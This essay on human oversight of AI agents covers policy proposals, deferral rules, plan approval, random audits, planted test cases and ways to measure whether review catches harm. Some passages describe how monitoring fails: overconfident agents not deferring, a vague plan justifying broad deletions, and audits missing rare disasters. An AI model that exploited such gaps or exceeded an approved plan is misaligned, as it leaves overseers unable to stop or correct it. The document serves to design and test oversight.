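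Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The Next Web reported that in October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, added that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

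The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries on 30 November to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction.

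That prospect makes human authority more important, because an AI system that helps to build its successor could pass on a fault that nobody has noticed. Mckernon and Shovelain likewise consider AI development the most important place to keep people in the loop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Of his proposals, the wait is closest to an approval step, but it would apply once per major model, not to each command. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the industry shape regulation to suit itself.

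These proposals could make somebody more clearly responsible for an AI system, provided that the person who can stop it also learns what it is doing. They do less to preserve the power to refuse. A stop button usually belongs to the system's owner or a government, so it is little help to a clerk or soldier who objects to what the owner or government wants.

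## Where should limited human attention go?

Being able to stop an AI system is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it is doing, and nobody can read 300 actions an hour. A company therefore has to choose what people review. It can have the system refer some cases to people, ask people to approve plans instead of single steps, audit a random sample of finished work, or plant test cases to keep reviewers alert.

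Planted tests have the best evidence, at least as a way to measure how well reviewers do. There is much less evidence that any of these arrangements helps reviewers catch more problems. The arithmetic supports giving most human attention to irreversible actions and some of the rest to randomly chosen ones.

### When should a system ask a person?

In selective deferral, a system handles most cases itself and passes the others to a person. It applies the break-even rule to one case at a time, and defers if:

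system's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives a common way to write the right-hand side for each available expert:

cost of deferring = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β

Here α is how much a mistake costs and β is the fixed price of asking.

Deferring to a person whenever the model is unsure doesn't help if the person finds the case just as hard. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) therefore proposed training the model to improve the results of the whole system, including the person's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag developed a better training method for this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They expect models with limited data or capacity to gain most, because these models can focus on cases where the expert is weak.

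Suppose a coding agent can ask the careful reviewer from the earlier example, who stops 60% of harmful actions and 10% of good ones, and whose thirty seconds cost 42 cents. The other numbers are invented:

| Action | Chance of harm | Cost of harm | Value if it goes well | Expected loss if the agent acts alone | Expected loss if the person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: compress a log file | 0.1% | $10 | $1 | $0.01 | $0.52 |
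| Costly but reversible: delete a folder that has a backup | 2% | $100 | $50 | $2.00 | $6.12 |
| Irreversible: delete a folder that has no backup | 2% | $1,000 | $50 | $20.00 | $13.32 |

The last figure adds up the harm the reviewer misses, the good deletions they block and the cost of their time:

0.02 × 0.4 × $1,000 + 0.98 × 0.1 × $50 + $0.42 = $13.32

So the agent should ask only about the folder without a backup. Even with review, the expected loss for that folder is $13.32, compared with $2 if the agent deletes a backed-up folder unsupervised. If a backup costs less than about $11, the company should make one and skip the review.

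### What if the system is confidently wrong?

An overconfident agent asks too rarely. With these numbers, it should ask about an irreversible deletion whenever the chance of harm is above 0.9%. If it estimates the chance at 0.1% when it is really 2%, it won't ask, so even an excellent reviewer can't help.

The system may not detect its mistake either. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that a system learning from reviewers gets feedback only on the cases it sends them. If it never sends them a certain kind of deletion, they can't correct its assessment of such deletions.

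The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns organisations not to assume that systems will hand over unusual cases to a person. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way for it to hand over. The EDPS cites Babylon Health, whose symptom checker gave British patients medical advice. In 2018 the health regulator described instances in which the software had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks.

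A company can avoid relying on the agent's confidence by deciding in advance which kinds of action need human approval. For example, a person would have to approve any deletion of data that has no backup, even if the agent considered it safe. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

### What if the reviewer is busy?

The review cost of 42 cents applies only if the reviewer is available immediately. If twenty cases are already waiting, the next one waits ten minutes, and the agent may sit idle. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes this delay in the decision, so the system is less likely to request a review when the queue is long. This makes sense for a routine change, but a company may prefer to have an irreversible action wait for review.

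Handing the whole case to a person can also waste information the system has. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a model has a patient's vital signs and a doctor can take the medical history. In some cases the right answer depends on both, and neither the model nor the doctor alone does better than a coin toss. Choosing which of them decides doesn't help, but giving the model the history does. Similarly, an agent could ask a developer whether a folder holds the only copy of anything, which might take five seconds to answer, and then decide for itself.

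### Is it better to approve plans?

People can also approve one plan instead of thirty separate steps. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests they read the plans, although it doesn't show how many bad ones they catch.

A plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, and a plan as vague as "remove old logs" can be used to justify deleting almost anything. A safer plan would name the folders, and software outside the model would block the agent from every other folder until the user approved a new plan.

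Mitchell and colleagues suggest another option: the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes at once. The user can then see how the changes fit together, which is hard when each one comes in a separate prompt. Irreversible steps would still need their own approval beforehand, because a review at the end would come too late.

### How much can a random audit find?

An agent that takes 300 actions an hour takes 12,000 in a 40-hour week. Spending thirty seconds approving each one would take 100 hours. Auditing 600 of them for five minutes each would take 50 hours, and the auditor would have ten times as long to think about each action.

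If a share p of the actions is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one harmful action is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5% of an agent's actions are harmful, an auditor who checks 600 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action. That chance is almost the same whether the agent took 12,000 actions or a million. If the auditor recognises only 60% of the harmful actions they see, they need to check about 1,000 to have the same chance.

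Audits are much worse at finding a single disaster. If one of the 12,000 actions was catastrophic, a sample of 600 has a 5% chance of including it, and by then the damage is done. The EDPS adds that people whose cases nobody samples may suffer errors that go unnoticed, especially if the system does badly for a small group. The EDPS recommends sampling every group and looking more closely at high-risk or low-confidence cases. The company should still choose part of the sample at random, since extra checks on low-confidence cases won't find mistakes the agent makes with high confidence.

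Reviewers seem to dislike checking everything. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred checking borderline grades or the AI's known weak spots. The researchers recorded participants' opinions but didn't compare how many errors each approach caught.

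### Do planted tests keep people alert?

Airport security staff look for bombs and guns that almost never appear, and people are worse at finding rare things. In a laboratory version of baggage screening cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in half. Tiredness makes the problem worse. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss aviation security research centre, reports a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

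Many airports respond with threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the software immediately shows whether it was planted. In the EU, screeners who miss too many of the planted images must retrain.

Screeners who scored higher on these tests also tended to catch more real prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score on planted images was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding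 the item in a covert test.

One or two planted images are too few to judge how well a screener performs. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend reaching at least 80% before an employer acts on a screener's score, which took 214 images on average.

The images also have to be convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third looked wrong in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. If screeners learn to spot the fakes, their scores will rise without making anybody safer.

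It is less clear that planting threats makes people catch more real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues to get people to miss fewer rare targets. Having two people search together didn't help, nor did forcing people to slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect more rare ones, but they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen the images.

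A company could plant dangerous commands among an agent's approval prompts, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and make sure the commands can't run. At 120 prompts an hour, with 3% of them planted, a reviewer would see 100 planted commands in about 28 hours of work. If one real action in a thousand is harmful, planted commands would outnumber harmful real ones by about thirty to one. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they know it contains no planted threat, and reviewers could make the same mistake about a command.

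### Which remedies have been tested?

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. Their position paper tests none of them, but other research bears on several:

| Group | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's | Mixed. Green cites experiments where it helped, but it didn't help in the heart-sound trial |
| Decision design | Review related changes together | No direct test of the catch rate |
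| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors and track review times | Planted tests predict real detection at one airport |
| Training and exercises | Practise the work without AI | Seeing failures in training can reduce automation bias but doesn't remove it |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks and rotate staff | Attention fades, but this doesn't show how much breaks help |
| Role design | Don't let reviewers profit from approving | Employers' interests influence reviewers, but the remedy itself is untested |

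The EDPS describes an EU study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to combine these measures. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired, so they can still work when reviewers have stopped paying attention. But monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge their productivity. Reviewers could also learn to look attentive without being so, for example by leaving a prompt open for thirty seconds without reading it.

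The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Besides the real-time and systemic oversight described earlier, it includes a compliance layer, where somebody enforces laws and contracts. It sets five conditions, which we can apply to the developer and the payroll folder:

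- Information must be available. The prompt has to show what is in the folder.
- The developer must be able to notice it. The payroll file can't be item 400 in a list.
- They must interpret it correctly, and know that there is no other copy.
- They must be able to act, which requires authority, skill and willingness.
- The intervention must be feasible. The agent has to wait long enough for them to stop it.

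Failure at any of these points can make the check useless, so the list is a good way to find out why a reviewer isn't catching anything. Gaube and her co-authors turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. This shows that people can use the template to find weaknesses, but it is still unknown whether organisations that use it suffer less harm.

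### Should an agency have to prove that its check works?

Under Green's proposal for "institutional oversight", a government agency must justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. It must consider whether the use is acceptable at all, how much individual discretion the decision needs, and whether the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. Routine decisions could be mostly automatic if the algorithm is trustworthy. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it.

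If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must first show that they can. Green suggests cheap laboratory tests with members of the public to find obvious problems, then tests with the staff who will oversee the algorithm. The agency would use the algorithm only if these tests suggested that it improved decisions and that staff could oversee it. The agency would then keep tracking staff overrides, including any racial differences in them.

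The agency would then publish its case and seek democratic approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology's uses and effects. The city council discusses the report in public before approving or rejecting the technology.

Both steps could have helped in Michigan, where the agency later reversed 85% of the fraud findings its computer had made alone. A trial of 20 cases might have exposed about 17 mistakes, but only if the people checking them had questioned the agency's faulty rules. Public review would have given outsiders a chance to object to those rules.

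Green's proposal hasn't been tested as a whole. It could also keep a bad human process in place, because he would leave decisions to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps. In the bail study, most judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. An agency should therefore have to test its existing human decisions as strictly as it tests the algorithm proposed to replace them. Companies don't need public approval for most of their software, but they can still run these tests.

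### How to find out whether a check does anything

The easiest number to collect is how often reviewers overrule the system, but it is hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it that often, but so will a reviewer who overrules one case in twenty at random.

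Changes in the disagreement rate are more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether disagreement falls as a session goes on, and whether people take longer over complicated actions. People who don't take longer may have stopped reading. It also helps to ask whether reviewers feel free to disagree. Poland's employment service let advisers overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

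Planted errors give a direct estimate of the catch rate. If a team catches 14 of 100, its true rate is probably between about 8% and 22%. The company should also mix in good actions that look slightly unusual, to measure how often the team wrongly stops them. The company can run the same test on its AI reviewer, as in Anthropic's study.

The best test of human review is to compare outcomes with and without it. A company can randomly send half of the AI actions it can undo to a reviewer and let the other half through. Suppose 2% of actions are harmful and the reviewer stops 60% of those, leaving 0.8%. The company would need about 1,500 actions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, it would need about 30,000 in each half, so for rare dangers it is more practical to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

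For irreversible actions, the company could run the experiment in an isolated copy of its system. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes systems that score each case by whether the person is more likely than the model to be right, and defer cases that score above a cut-off. If the agent already defers cases this way, the company could instead compare the results of cases just above and just below the cut-off. These cases should be nearly alike except for who decided them, so a difference in results would suggest that having a person decide caused it.

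Whichever comparison the company uses, it should count the good actions the reviewer stopped and the hours the agent spent waiting, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would appear perfect.
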